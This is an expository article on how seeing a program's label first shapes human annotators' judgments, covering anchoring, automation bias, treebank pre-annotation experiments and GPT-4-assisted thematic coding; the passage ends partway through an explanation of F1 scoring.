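# How seeing a machine's label first changes human judgments of a text

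## What does it mean to show the label first, and how is the effect measured?

Many jobs involve sorting texts into categories. Linguists mark each word as a noun or a verb, social scientists assign themes to interview answers, moderators decide whether a post is toxic, and fact-checkers decide whether a claim is false. Programs can now make a first pass at all of these tasks. A machine label is a category, score or verdict that a program assigns to a text and that a person then sees. A reviewer is anyone who accepts or changes that label. When the goal is to build a dataset, reviewers are called annotators, and adding machine labels to the texts in advance is called pre-annotation.

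Showing the label first is attractive because it saves time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) write that annotation that used to take weeks now takes days. But someone who has already seen the word "toxic" may read the post differently than they would have without it. Human review would then be a weaker check than it looks. And because reviewed labels often go into training the next model, an error the reviewer misses can reappear in that model.

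### One message, four workflows

Someone posts "You people never learn" under a local news story. "You people" may mean the town council, which has dug up the same road three times, or the immigrant family in the photograph. A program labels the post toxic.

In the simplest workflow, a reviewer reads the post and the story and answers without any mention of a program. In an experiment, people who work this way are the unaided control group. Suppose four in ten of them call the post toxic.

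In label-first review, reviewers see a machine's label, such as "toxic", when they open a post, and they decide whether to keep that label. Suppose six in ten reviewers keep "toxic", but four in ten would have chosen it without seeing the label. We can't tell whether the label influenced any particular one of the six, so researchers can measure the effect only by comparing a group that saw the label with a group that didn't.

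In judgment-first review, the reviewer records a judgment, such as "not toxic", before seeing the machine's label, and may then revise the judgment. Any change of mind is then visible for each post. But committing to an answer first may make it harder to abandon, so figures from this workflow may not hold for label-first review.

In the last workflow, one reviewer sees the machine's label before judging a post, and a second judges the same post without seeing the label or the first reviewer's answer. If they disagree, they discuss it or a third person decides. The second reviewer can catch a machine error that the first accepted, unless the second reviewer independently makes the same mistake.

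Researchers who study AI advice in general use other names for the two orders. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, call them AI-first and human-first protocols. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call them concurrent and sequential. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used the sequential order and four used the concurrent one (some used both). Much of this wider literature therefore measures people who answered before they saw any advice, whereas an annotator who corrects pre-annotations sees the label from the start.

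### Anchoring, automation bias and good advice

Anchoring is the shift of a judgment toward a value the judge saw beforehand. The idea goes back to Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune and asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65, and paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap. Starting points that people work out for themselves have a similar effect. Students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while those shown the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. By the same logic, a reviewer's own first judgment can also act as an anchor.

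Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its reliability warrants. Much of the early work on it came from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments from the 1990s, distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid missed it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In text review, a moderator makes an omission error by passing over an abusive post that the program left unflagged, and a commission error by taking down a harmless post that it flagged. Mosier and colleagues, in a formal definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, attribute the fault to the person's procedure, which is to use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

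Anchoring and automation bias overlap, but they are not the same. A label pencilled in by a colleague could anchor a reviewer with no machine involved. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, so a shift in the reviewer's judgment is not enough to diagnose it. One also has to know how reliable the label was.

This matters because taking advice is often the right thing to do. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 55 percent chance that "You people never learn" is harmless, and the program labels it toxic. The reviewer knows that the program is right on 80 percent of posts, toxic and harmless alike. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence, multiplies 0.45 by 0.8 for "toxic" and 0.55 by 0.2 for "harmless". The results are 0.36 and 0.11, so the probability that the post is toxic is about 77 percent, and the reviewer should change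 their answer. If they had started out 90 percent sure that the post was harmless, the same label would raise the probability of "toxic" to only 31 percent, and they should keep their answer. These conclusions depend on the program being right 80 percent of the time on posts of this sort. If it is right only 55 percent of the time on ambiguous posts, the reviewer who started at 55 percent should now think "toxic" and "harmless" equally likely.

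Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025), disputes that a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues showed anchoring bias. Crowd workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with advice from a simple statistical model (logistic regression). The experimenters told the workers that the model was 85 percent accurate and let them see it be about that accurate in training, then gave them advice that was right about 60 percent of the time. When the advice was wrong, the workers did worse than a group that had none, which Rastogi and colleagues took as support for anchoring bias. Collins replies that acting on a credible claim about accuracy is not a bias, and that the advised workers did markedly better than the unaided group when the advice was right. He has a good case against the word “bias”, but wrong advice still adds errors to the resulting labels, even if the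 reviewers were sensible to follow it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two standards for judging whether a person relies on advice appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a correct recommendation or rejects a wrong one. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person defers to an adviser they can expect to outperform them, even when the adviser turns out to be wrong.

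The two errors that matter most when people review machine labels are undercorrection, which means accepting a wrong label, and overcorrection, which means changing a right one. Beck and colleagues measure undercorrection as the share of all wrong labels that reviewers accept, and overcorrection as the share of all right labels that they change. Both rates are based only on the outcome, not on the reviewer's reasoning.

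### A hundred texts

An invented example shows how the measures can differ. A tool labels 100 texts yes or no and is right on 80. One group of reviewers judges the texts unaided, and a comparable group sees the tool's label before judging each text.

| | Unaided | Label-first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the tool's 80 right labels | 70 | 76 |
| Answers matching the tool's 20 wrong labels | 6 | 12 |
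| Agreement with the tool, all 100 texts | 76 | 88 |
| Correct answers | 84 | 84 |

The unaided reviewers get 70 texts right along with the tool and 14 right against it. The label-first reviewers get 76 and 8. Accuracy is 84 percent both times, and a study that reported nothing else would find no effect. Yet the label-first reviewers share twice as many of the tool's errors. Their undercorrection rate is 12 in 20, or 60 percent, and their overcorrection rate is 4 in 80, or 5 percent. (How many machine errors survive in the finished dataset depends on the undercorrection rate and on how many there were to begin with.)

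Agreement with the tool does rise, from 76 to 88 percent, but this measure doesn't show that half of the 12 extra matches are improvements and half are mistakes.

The tie at 84 depends on how accurate this tool is. Seeing the label first adds 7.5 percentage points to the reviewers' accuracy where the label is right and subtracts 30 where it is wrong. If the same reviewers, with the same habits, used a tool that was right on 90 texts, seeing the label first would raise their accuracy from about 86 percent unaided to about 90 percent. With a tool that was right on 60, it would lower their accuracy from about 81 percent to 73. Overall accuracy measured with one tool is therefore a poor guide to accuracy with another, and separate figures for right and wrong labels are a somewhat better one.

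Researchers can measure the share of people who switch only if they record a first answer. Suppose judgment-first reviewers of 100 texts start with the unaided group's answers and end with the label-first group's. They initially disagree with the tool on 24 texts and switch to its answer on 12 of them, which is 12 percent of all decisions and half of all disagreements. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts such cases by who was right at first. In this example, the reviewers were wrong and the tool right on ten texts, and they switched on six, a relative AI reliance of 60 percent. The reviewers were right and the tool wrong on 14 texts, and they kept their answer on eight, a relative self-reliance of 57 percent. The other 76 texts can't be used to measure reliance because the first answer already matched the label. Raees and Papangelis similarly criticize raw percentages of agreement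 and switching because neither shows whether the person was right to follow the tool.

Inter-annotator agreement, or how often independent annotators give the same text the same label, is a common substitute for measuring quality when nobody knows the right answers. Beck and colleagues warn that it may overestimate quality when the annotators have all seen the same pre-annotations. The example supports this warning. If two reviewers judge every text, each matching the tool at the rates in the table and independently of the other, two unaided reviewers agree with each other on 74 percent of texts and two label-first reviewers on 83 percent. Projects often correct these figures for chance agreement. If yes and no are equally common, the corrected score rises from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The label-first dataset is clearly better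 by this measure, though each reviewer is exactly as accurate as before. The number of texts on which both reviewers accept the same wrong machine label rises from about two to about seven. It is between three and four if one reviewer sees the label first and the other never sees it, as in the fourth workflow. Real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult texts, so all these counts of shared errors would be higher in practice.

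The time a reviewer takes is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a quick acceptance may mean that the label was obviously right or that the reviewer barely looked. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggested figures by hand, imitating typical errors of language models, and presented them as an AI's. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a correct suggestion and 54 on a wrong one, and total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. In a regression that controlled for other factors, however, longer work was associated with less undercorrection and more overcorrection.

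### The control group and the gold standard

Romeo and Conti found that the usual measure of automation bias is agreement with incorrect recommendations. In the invented example, reviewers who saw the label first agreed with the tool's wrong answer on 12 texts out of 20. But the unaided reviewers gave the same wrong answer as the tool on six texts, so seeing the label accounts for about six of the 12. Without an unaided control group, researchers would attribute all 12 to the label. Beck and colleagues had no such group, since every participant saw a suggestion. Their design allows a comparison between ways of organising review, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted errors people would have made by themselves.

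Skitka's first experiment used a control group to measure how an automated aid changed performance. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, some of them with an aid that prompted them about events on the screen. The aid gave no prompt for six events out of 100. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students who had never had one. But over all 100 events the aided students did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. On six further events the aid gave a wrong directive, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. These commission errors had no baseline, because students without an aid had no directive to follow. Text labelling is easier to study in this respect, because an unaided reviewer can arrive at the tool's wrong label alone, which gives a baseline for both kinds of error.

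The same pattern appears in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6 percent. Whether such a system helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. In *Automation bias*, a review centred on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) observe that most research finds better overall performance with decision aids but often overlooks the new errors they introduce.

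For a fair comparison, chance should decide who sees the labels, and both groups should judge the same texts under the same instructions. Knowing what people would have answered alone also lets a researcher compare the joint result with the person alone, the machine alone, and the best result possible from combining their information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds what people would have answered alone into its definition of reliance. In the example, the person alone scores 84, the tool alone 80, and the person with the tool 84. The person and the tool are both wrong on only six texts, so a reviewer who always knew which of the two to believe would score 94.

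Each of these scores requires a gold standard, the set of labels that a study treats as correct, and the people who make it must not have seen the machine's labels. If a project used the label-first reviewers' answers as its gold standard, the tool would score 88 instead of 80, and an unaided reviewer who rightly rejected one of the 12 wrong labels would lose a point for it. Beck and colleagues avoided scoring reviewers against one another by using labels that experts had produced in a two-step process for an earlier dataset.

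Questions about greenhouse-gas tables have right answers, but whether "You people never learn" is toxic may not, even for experts who have read the whole thread. Where experts remain divided, a study can't count undercorrections or overcorrections. It can report only how readers' judgments differed with the label, for example that four in ten called the post toxic without it and six in ten with it. That difference measures the label's influence, but not which group read the post better.

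## Does correcting a program's grammatical labels bias the annotators?

The effect of a machine label is easier to look for in grammar than in toxicity, because written guidelines settle most grammatical cases. Part-of-speech tagging gives every word a word class. In "You need help", "you" is a pronoun, "need" a verb and "help" a noun. Dependency parsing links every word except the root to its head, the word it depends on, and labels the relation between them. Here "need" is the root, "you" is its subject and "help" is its object.

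A program can get this partly wrong. If it mistakes "help" for a verb, which it is in "You help", it will probably get the relation wrong too, even if it correctly attaches the word to "need". Researchers keep separate scores for these errors. Tagging accuracy is the share of words with the right word class. The unlabelled attachment score is the share with the right head, and the labelled attachment score is the share with both the right head and the right relation. In this example, the program would score two out of three for tags, three out of three for heads, and two out of three for heads with relations. A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated with such structures. Annotators often build one by correcting a program's output, which is a form of label-first review.

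### The original case for correcting

The practice owes much to the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English that became the standard material for training and testing English parsers. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes an experiment from the beginning of the project, which started in 1989. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four 2,000-word texts by hand, then corrected the tags that PARTS, a statistical tagger from AT&T Bell Labs, had given to four others.

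Tagging by hand took an average of 44 minutes per 1,000 words, and correcting took 20. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 7.2 percent of words when they tagged by hand and on 4.1 percent when they corrected. Their error rate was 5.4 percent by hand and 4.0 percent with the program's help. The rate with the program's help falls to 3.4 percent without one text full of a chemical-formula symbol that the guidelines had not covered. By these measures, correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate. Treebank projects for German, French and Arabic also started from automatic output.

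The design favoured correcting, though. Every annotator tagged by hand first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected, and their training had consisted of fifteen hours of correcting and only six of tagging. The benchmark was also a problem. The eight texts came from the Brown Corpus, and Marcus made the benchmark by converting their existing tags and correcting the result by hand. PARTS had learned to tag from the same corpus. If PARTS had picked up a mistake from the corpus, and it survived both the annotator's and the benchmark's hand correction, it would have counted as a right answer. These problems could explain some or all of the 1.4-point difference in errors, but they couldn't plausibly explain why correcting took half the time.

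### Two annotators and eight taggers

In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) trained eight versions of a tagger called MElt on between 10 and 37,990 sentences of the Penn Treebank. Their accuracy ranged from 66.5 to 96.4 percent, so the study could compare the effects of bad and good taggers, which an experiment with one tagger can't do. The two annotators knew a fair amount of linguistics, but neither was a linguist or a native speaker of English. The stronger annotator had tagged texts before.

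To look for bias, they tagged 50 sentences by hand and later corrected a tagger's output on the same sentences. Half of that output came from the best tagger and half from a version that was trained on only 50 sentences and was 81.6 percent accurate. The table gives the annotators' accuracy in percent.

| | By hand | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker annotator, best tagger | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| Weaker annotator, poor tagger | 94.6 | 95.2 |
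| Stronger annotator, best tagger | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| Stronger annotator, poor tagger | 98.1 | 95.8 |

Each half contained a little over 500 words, so the weaker annotator made about 15 fewer mistakes with the best tagger, and the stronger made about 12 more with the poor one. These are tiny numbers from two people. Both annotators had also tagged the same sentences before, which may have helped the weaker one and makes the stronger one's decline more striking. Fort and Sagot thought the stronger annotator's extra mistakes were so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them. Both annotators said they concentrated more when there were no tags to correct, but felt that tagging everything by hand made oversights more likely.

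The kind of mistake changed as well. The stronger annotator made scattered errors when tagging by hand. Correcting the best tagger's output hardly changed the total, but four of the roughly nine errors were now past participles tagged as adjectives, a mistake the tagger often made. (In "the shop was closed", "closed" could be either.) A model trained on the finished tags can learn a repeated error as if it were a rule, while scattered errors are mostly noise. A second annotator who starts from the same output is also less likely to catch the repeated error. Agreement between the two annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.947 by hand and 0.983 with the best tagger, and some of that increase may come from shared mistakes.

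Working time did not reveal these effects. The stronger annotator needed about seven and a half minutes to tag ten sentences by hand and about two and a half to correct the best tagger's output. Correcting the 81.6 percent tagger's output took about as long as correcting the best tagger's, even though it lowered the stronger annotator's accuracy by more than two points. Only the 66.5 percent tagger slowed the annotators significantly. Fort and Sagot suggest that reading a sentence takes the same time however good its tags are, so once errors are fairly rare, reducing them further saves little time.

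All these scores were measured against the Penn Treebank's tags, which its annotators had produced by correcting a program. Fort and Sagot judged the stronger annotator's unaided version to be better than this reference, so an unaided annotator could lose points for correct tags.

### Three gold standards for the same sentences

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, avoided this problem by building the gold standard three times, each from a different starting point. Their annotators were five MIT students who had trained for two months and then spent five months annotating a treebank of learners' English. For the study, they annotated 360 sentences (6,979 words) from essays by upper-intermediate learners. The researchers chose two combinations of tagger and parser that were about equally accurate but often disagreed. One combined the Turbo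 tagger with the Turbo parser, and the other combined the Stanford tagger with the RBG parser.

Four students worked on each sentence, with their roles assigned at random. The first annotated it from scratch, the second reviewed the first one's work, the third reviewed Turbo's output, and the fourth reviewed RBG's. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation. To approve each line, they had to delete a mark on it, which was meant to stop them from passing over a word without thinking. This produced one human-based gold standard and two parser-based ones. The two parsers' labelled attachment scores on each are below.

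| Starting point of the gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The Turbo and RBG parsers tie when scored against the human-based standard. Each leads on the standard corrected from its own output, Turbo by more than four points and RBG by more than three. Anyone who used one of these parser-based standards to choose a parser would have picked the one whose output had been corrected to make it. The same problem would arise if a language model were scored against corrected versions of its own labels.

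When a parser is scored against a reviewer's corrected version of its own output, its score is the share of words whose analysis the reviewer left unchanged. Turbo's analysis differed from the human-based version on about 18 words in 100, but the reviewers who started from Turbo's output changed only about 11 in 100.

Each parser also scored about two and a half points higher on the standard built from the other's output than on the human-based one. Both had learned from the same treebank and made many of the same choices, so a reviewer who left one of Turbo's choices unchanged often raised RBG's score as well. A gold standard built from one parser's output can therefore overstate the accuracy of parsers in general, not just the one that produced it.

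This is strong evidence that the first label influences the annotator. Roles were assigned at random, and a single reviewer worked on each parser's output, so the two parser-based standards differ systematically only in their starting point. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the result, since each student had already annotated about 800 sentences and reviewed a similar number.

Huang, Murakami and colleagues found the same inflation with a different method in *Dependency parsing of learner English*, using parsers available in 2015. Huang and Korhonen worked on both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent check. Two doctoral students in linguistics, one of whom did most of the work, corrected the Stanford parser's output on 1,000 learner sentences. They then reviewed every word on which any of six other parser settings had disagreed with the Stanford one, and could revise their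 corrections. The Stanford setting ranked first of the seven on every score when measured against the first version. It dropped to fifth on both attachment scores when measured against the revised version, and its labelled score fell from 88.0 to 86.1.

When the annotators revised their first pass, the mistakes they found were mostly parser errors they had accepted. They had kept the Stanford parser's choice of head in 1,644 cases where at least one other parser disagreed with it, and they corrected 11.7 percent of these on a second look. They had changed the head in 893 cases, and they corrected only 1.2 percent of those. The first pass therefore showed undercorrection, with very little overcorrection. Many of the surviving errors involved choices that are hard for anyone. In "go to work", for example, "work" can be read as a verb or a noun.

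The second round had its own anchoring problem because it showed the annotators the other parsers' answers. That may have exaggerated how far those parsers caught up. It also didn't correct any error that all seven settings had made.

### Was the human-based version better?

Scores can be inflated even when reviewers make no mistakes, because a reviewer may accept a defensible analysis that they would not have chosen themselves. This raises the parser's score without making the dataset worse. So Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student, who had neither annotated nor reviewed the sentence, rank the versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which.

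The judges tended to prefer the human-based version. They preferred its choice of head over the Turbo-based one in 64 percent of 444 differences and over the RBG-based one in 61 percent of 435. The corresponding figures were 62 and 58 percent for relations and 64 and 57 percent for tags, though the 57 percent result was not statistically significant. The judges had trained alongside the annotators and attended the same weekly meetings, so they may have favoured the group's own habits. But a treebank is supposed to apply one set of conventions consistently, so people who know those conventions are the right judges.

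The judges preferred the human-based labels most strongly where a reviewer had approved one parser's label and the other parser had given a different one. There, depending on the parser, they chose the human-based head 78 or 79 percent of the time and the human-based tag 74 or 85 percent of the time. When both parsers had given the same label and the human-based label differed, the judges were close to evenly split on tags and relations (52 percent each) and modestly preferred the human-based heads (58 percent).

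If Turbo attaches "with the head teacher" to one word and RBG attaches it to another, at least one of them must be wrong, but a reviewer who sees only Turbo's version can't tell that the parsers disagree. If both parsers choose the same word, the label is more likely to be right, and an annotator who worked from scratch and chose a different word is about as likely to be wrong as the parsers are. Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that annotators review the labels on which several parsers agree and do the rest from scratch. This would keep much of the time savings, but it would not address errors the parsers share, and the preference for human-based heads suggests that such errors exist.

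They also measured how often people agree without seeing a program's labels. Two students annotated each of 300 newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of the versions. The reviewed versions matched on 95.65 percent of tags. Marcus's annotators, who were new to the job, had agreed on 96.5 percent when they corrected the same program output (leaving out the text with the chemical formulas). The higher figure is consistent with a shared starting point producing part of the agreement, though the texts were different.

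Taggers of the time scored over 97 percent on this part of the treebank, which Berzak and colleagues describe as better than human agreement. Each student may still have been as accurate as the taggers, because two annotators who are each right on 97.8 percent of words and make their mistakes independently will agree on only about 95.7 percent.

### A Czech experiment that found no loss

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*. Four annotators worked on eight Czech texts of 1,250 words each, taken from translations of the Wall Street Journal. On each text, two of them corrected the output of UDPipe 2, a parser combined with a Czech language model, and the other two started from scratch. The pairs swapped roles between texts, and nobody annotated the same text twice.

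On texts where the annotators had no other help, both groups attached 96.5 percent of words to the right head. The labelled scores were 95.0 percent for correcting and 94.5 percent for working from scratch. On other texts, the annotators had automatic checks for breaches of the guidelines, an existing analysis of the sentence's meaning, or both. With both aids, the labelled scores rose to 96.6 percent for correcting and 96.8 percent for working from scratch, so the aids affected accuracy more than the starting point did. Over the whole experiment, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting.

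On the texts without other help, Mikulová and colleagues found that agreement between annotators on the relations, corrected for chance, was 0.99 when they corrected the parser's output and 0.96 when they worked from scratch. They attribute the difference to the parser's influence on the annotators' judgments, but conclude that this influence did no harm. They never compared a parser's score against a standard made from its own output with its score against one made from scratch, so their results don't contradict the inflated scores at MIT. The two teams disagree only about whether the finished annotation is worse.

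Even that disagreement shrinks when the judges' votes at MIT are converted into a rough difference in accuracy. The human-based and Turbo-based versions assigned different heads to 444 of the 6,979 words. If the judge's preferred version was right each time and the other was wrong, the human-based version was right on about 124 more words, a lead of 1.8 percentage points. The same calculation gives it a lead of 1.4 points over the RBG-based version.

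But two people had worked on the human-based version and only one on each of the others. The second person changed 2.8 percent of the heads the first had chosen. If most of those changes were improvements, one person working from scratch at MIT did about as well as one person correcting a parser, which matches the Czech result. The reviews may have helped, since in the newspaper experiment they raised agreement on heads from 93.1 to 94.2 percent. The extra person may also explain part of the disagreement with Marcus, whose annotators worked alone when they tagged by hand. Neither the Czech team nor the MIT team had a second person review the corrected parser output, which would have been the fairest comparison with the two-person human version.

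Parser quality probably matters too. The MIT parsers scored about 82 on the human-based standard. The Czech parser had scored about 91 on similar text, but somewhat less in the experiment because some annotation rules had changed. An annotator who starts from a better parse has fewer errors to miss. The stronger annotator's results in Fort and Sagot's experiment fit this, since they almost didn't change with the best tagger but got clearly worse with the poor one.

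The MIT parsers were trained on ordinary web text and then applied to learners' essays full of mistakes, whereas the Czech annotators worked with edited newspaper prose. But Berzak and colleagues report the same results on versions of the sentences with the learners' errors corrected, which makes domain a less convincing explanation for the studies' different results.

To make the Czech gold standard, Mikulová and colleagues compared all four annotations of each text, and the people who had set the guidelines settled the differences. This safeguard would reveal a parser error that both correctors had accepted if either of the other two annotators had chosen differently. But whoever settled such a case would have seen the parser's answer in at least two of the four versions, and the researchers do not report hiding which versions had started from the parser. If the people deciding gave any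 weight to how many annotators had chosen each answer, this would have favored the parser's errors.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest loss. The half-point lead for correcting comes from only 2,500 words, and each of the two averages has a standard deviation of about half a point, so a true loss of up to about one point would be compatible with the results. The four annotators also differed widely, taking from 50 to 280 minutes for the same amount of text, so their results are weak evidence of how others would behave. I trust the saving in time, and the absence of a large loss with a good parser, more than the claim that correcting does no harm.

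### Do annotators notice a bad tool?

The evidence so far suggests that the damage depends on how many wrong labels a program supplies, and on whether people become more careful when it supplies many. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025), in *Pre-annotation Matters*, give some evidence on the second point. They annotated 558 sentences in Alsatian, a group of German dialects for which no parser existed. Their tools included parsers trained on standard German, a parser trained on a mixture of German and related dialects, and Mistral Large, a general-purpose language model from 2024. For each sentence, they gave the two annotators output from different tools, chosen at random. After each batch, the annotators discussed their differences and agreed on a final version.

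Measured against the final version, Mistral Large got 89 percent of the tags right, the best result of any tool, but its labelled attachment score was only 45. One of the German parsers got 82 percent of the tags right and scored 60 on attachment. The annotators kept most of Mistral's tags and rejected about half of its attachments. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that annotators adapt their effort to the quality they perceive. They also suspect that the annotators relied too much on the tags, which looked good enough, and too little on the attachments.

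The first conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. An annotator who caught the same fraction of errors in every tool's output would also disagree more with the worse tools, without adapting at all. The two annotators were also co-authors of the paper and knew it was about pre-annotation. The researchers acknowledge that because nobody annotated from scratch, the experiment can't show whether the tools made the annotations better or worse.

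The annotators' tags before discussion show a slight influence from the tools. They matched Mistral's on 92 or 93 percent of words, but only 89 percent of Mistral's tags remained in the final version. So when the two annotators compared their work, they changed some tags that one of them had accepted. Because they had started with different tools, comparing their tags could reveal an error that one tool had introduced. If both had started with Mistral's output, they might have accepted the same wrong tag and never discussed it.

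Using several tools has limits, however, because they can make the same mistake. In a sentence meaning "Mister Hamel stood up all pale", three of the tools mislabeled the perfect-tense auxiliary as the "is" of "he is pale". Under the mixed procedure proposed at MIT, an annotator would have reviewed that error as a label the programs agreed on.

### What the program leaves unmarked

In tagging and parsing, every word must have a label, so an annotator always has something to check. Named-entity annotators, by contrast, must find the names of people, places, organisations or, in biology, genes and proteins, and leave everything else alone. Fort, Ehrmann and Nazarenko (2009), in *Towards a Methodology for Named Entities Annotation*, explain why this is hard even without a program. Annotators must decide whether Santa Claus or the Kennedys count as persons, and whether to mark "the new president"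 and "he" as well as "Barack Obama". In a microbiology project, their annotators described about 20 percent of the tags in a sample as uncertain.

Annotators may favour the entities, such as names, that a program has already marked and so overlook those it missed. Fort and Sagot attribute this claim to earlier work by Fort and others but give no figures. The effect is plausible because it matches the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulations, but testing it requires an experiment that counts the entities annotators miss with and without pre-annotation. Counting the wrong marks they accept would not reveal the problem, because the program leaves no mark on an entity it misses.

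Better coverage seems to help. Fort and Sagot summarise a 2008 experiment by Alex and colleagues in which curators read biomedical papers and recorded interactions between proteins. Perfect pre-annotation cut the curators' time by more than a third and led them to find more of the relevant information, while imperfect pre-annotation cut their time by a little less than a quarter. One curator also preferred a program that marked more of the relevant items to one whose marks were more often right. This would make sense if false marks are easier to delete than missing ones are to notice, but it was only one person's preference, and Alex and colleagues thought the curator's style of working might explain it.

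## What happens when the label is a matter of interpretation?

In 2022, New York City's health department and two partner organisations held small group conversations about the pandemic. One participant praised a place that ran activities for children and added, "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that." Community workers later wrote a list of themes for sorting such remarks, and it isn't obvious which theme fits this remark. A language model's suggested label was "employers", but that theme covers employers' influence on people's health decisions, and the speaker mentions no such decision. Another theme covers resources that helped people through the pandemic, and its definition mentions employment. One could also argue for trust in community organisations, or for no theme at all.

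Social scientists call this work coding and the list of themes and definitions a codebook. A codebook often leaves more open to interpretation than a grammar guideline does. In this codebook, "reducing barriers" is listed among the good things community organisations do, but its definition covers any mention of a barrier, and its example is about a doctor who didn't listen. A coder who follows the theme's name will code different remarks from one who follows its definition, and both can defend their choices.

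If a machine label changes a reader's mind about a text like "You people never learn", the reader may have made a mistake, noticed something they had overlooked, or swapped one reasonable reading for another. The *Call for Papers* for NLPerspectives, a workshop on differences between annotators, describes subjective tasks as ones in which "multiple points of view may be equally valid". Researchers can't score every shift toward the machine as an error, but they can measure how these shifts change the conclusions people draw from the data.

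### Five readers for each excerpt

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired crowdworkers to code 200 excerpts from the New York conversations with the community workers' 20 themes. Five people read each excerpt, which averaged about 590 characters, and ticked every theme that applied. One group worked unaided. Three groups saw themes suggested by the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The first saw them as a line of text, the second as the same line marked as coming from AI, and the third as highlighted options in the form. Another group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. Each person worked in only one group.

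The table gives the average percentage of GPT-4's suggested themes that the annotators also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions.

| Annotators choosing the suggested theme | Unaided | Shown GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40 | 81–87 |
| At least four of five | 24 | 56–65 |
| All five | 8 | 28–38 |

The highest figure for all five annotators was 38 percent, with the highlighted form. Llama's suggestions had less effect, with a majority of annotators agreeing with 65 percent of them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

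These figures are for majority labels from groups of five, and voting magnifies a change in individual behaviour. If each annotator independently chooses a suggested theme 45 percent of the time, a majority of five will choose it 41 percent of the time. If the individual rate rises to 70 percent, the majority will choose it 84 percent of the time. Real annotators aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the share of majority labels matching the model's can double without anyone accepting twice as many suggestions.

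The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt, and those who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent between 66 and 79. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference, so assistance may not have slowed the coding itself. Treebank annotators did save a lot of time, probably because correcting a parse spares them dozens of small decisions, whereas a suggested theme only spares annotators from ticking a few boxes after they have read the whole excerpt.

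Annotators who saw suggestions said they understood the task and the community better. Each annotator also answered two test questions on which earlier annotators had almost all agreed. About 12 percent of these answers were wrong, with no significant difference between groups. The suggestions evidently didn't stop people from reading, but the test questions were too easy to show how carefully anyone weighed the hard cases.

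The preprint lists 410 annotators, while the abstract that Schroeder and colleagues published in July 2025 lists 350. The design required 350, because it had five New York groups and two groups for a set of Boston conversations, and each group needed 50 people coding 20 excerpts each. Some people coded fewer, and some excerpts had extra readers, which could account for the larger number. Both versions describe the same findings.

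### A rare theme becomes a common one

One of the themes, "basing decisions on data", was for people who considered research or evidence when deciding whether to get vaccinated. A majority of the annotators who worked unaided applied it to four of the 200 excerpts, while a majority of those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19.

This changes what the results seem to show about motives. In the unaided coding, "data" was by far the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions, behind getting back to normal (16 excerpts) and not wanting to catch the virus (21). In the assisted coding, it tied for second. A health department planning its next campaign could draw opposite conclusions about whether to publish more statistics, depending on which coding it used, even though five people had read every excerpt in each.

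The suggestions also changed how good GPT-4 appeared to be. Researchers usually score a program on such a task with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's labels that are also in the gold standard, and recall is the share of the gold standard's labels that the program found. F1 therefore equals twice the number of labels the two have in common, divided by the total number of labels in both. A perfect score is 1.

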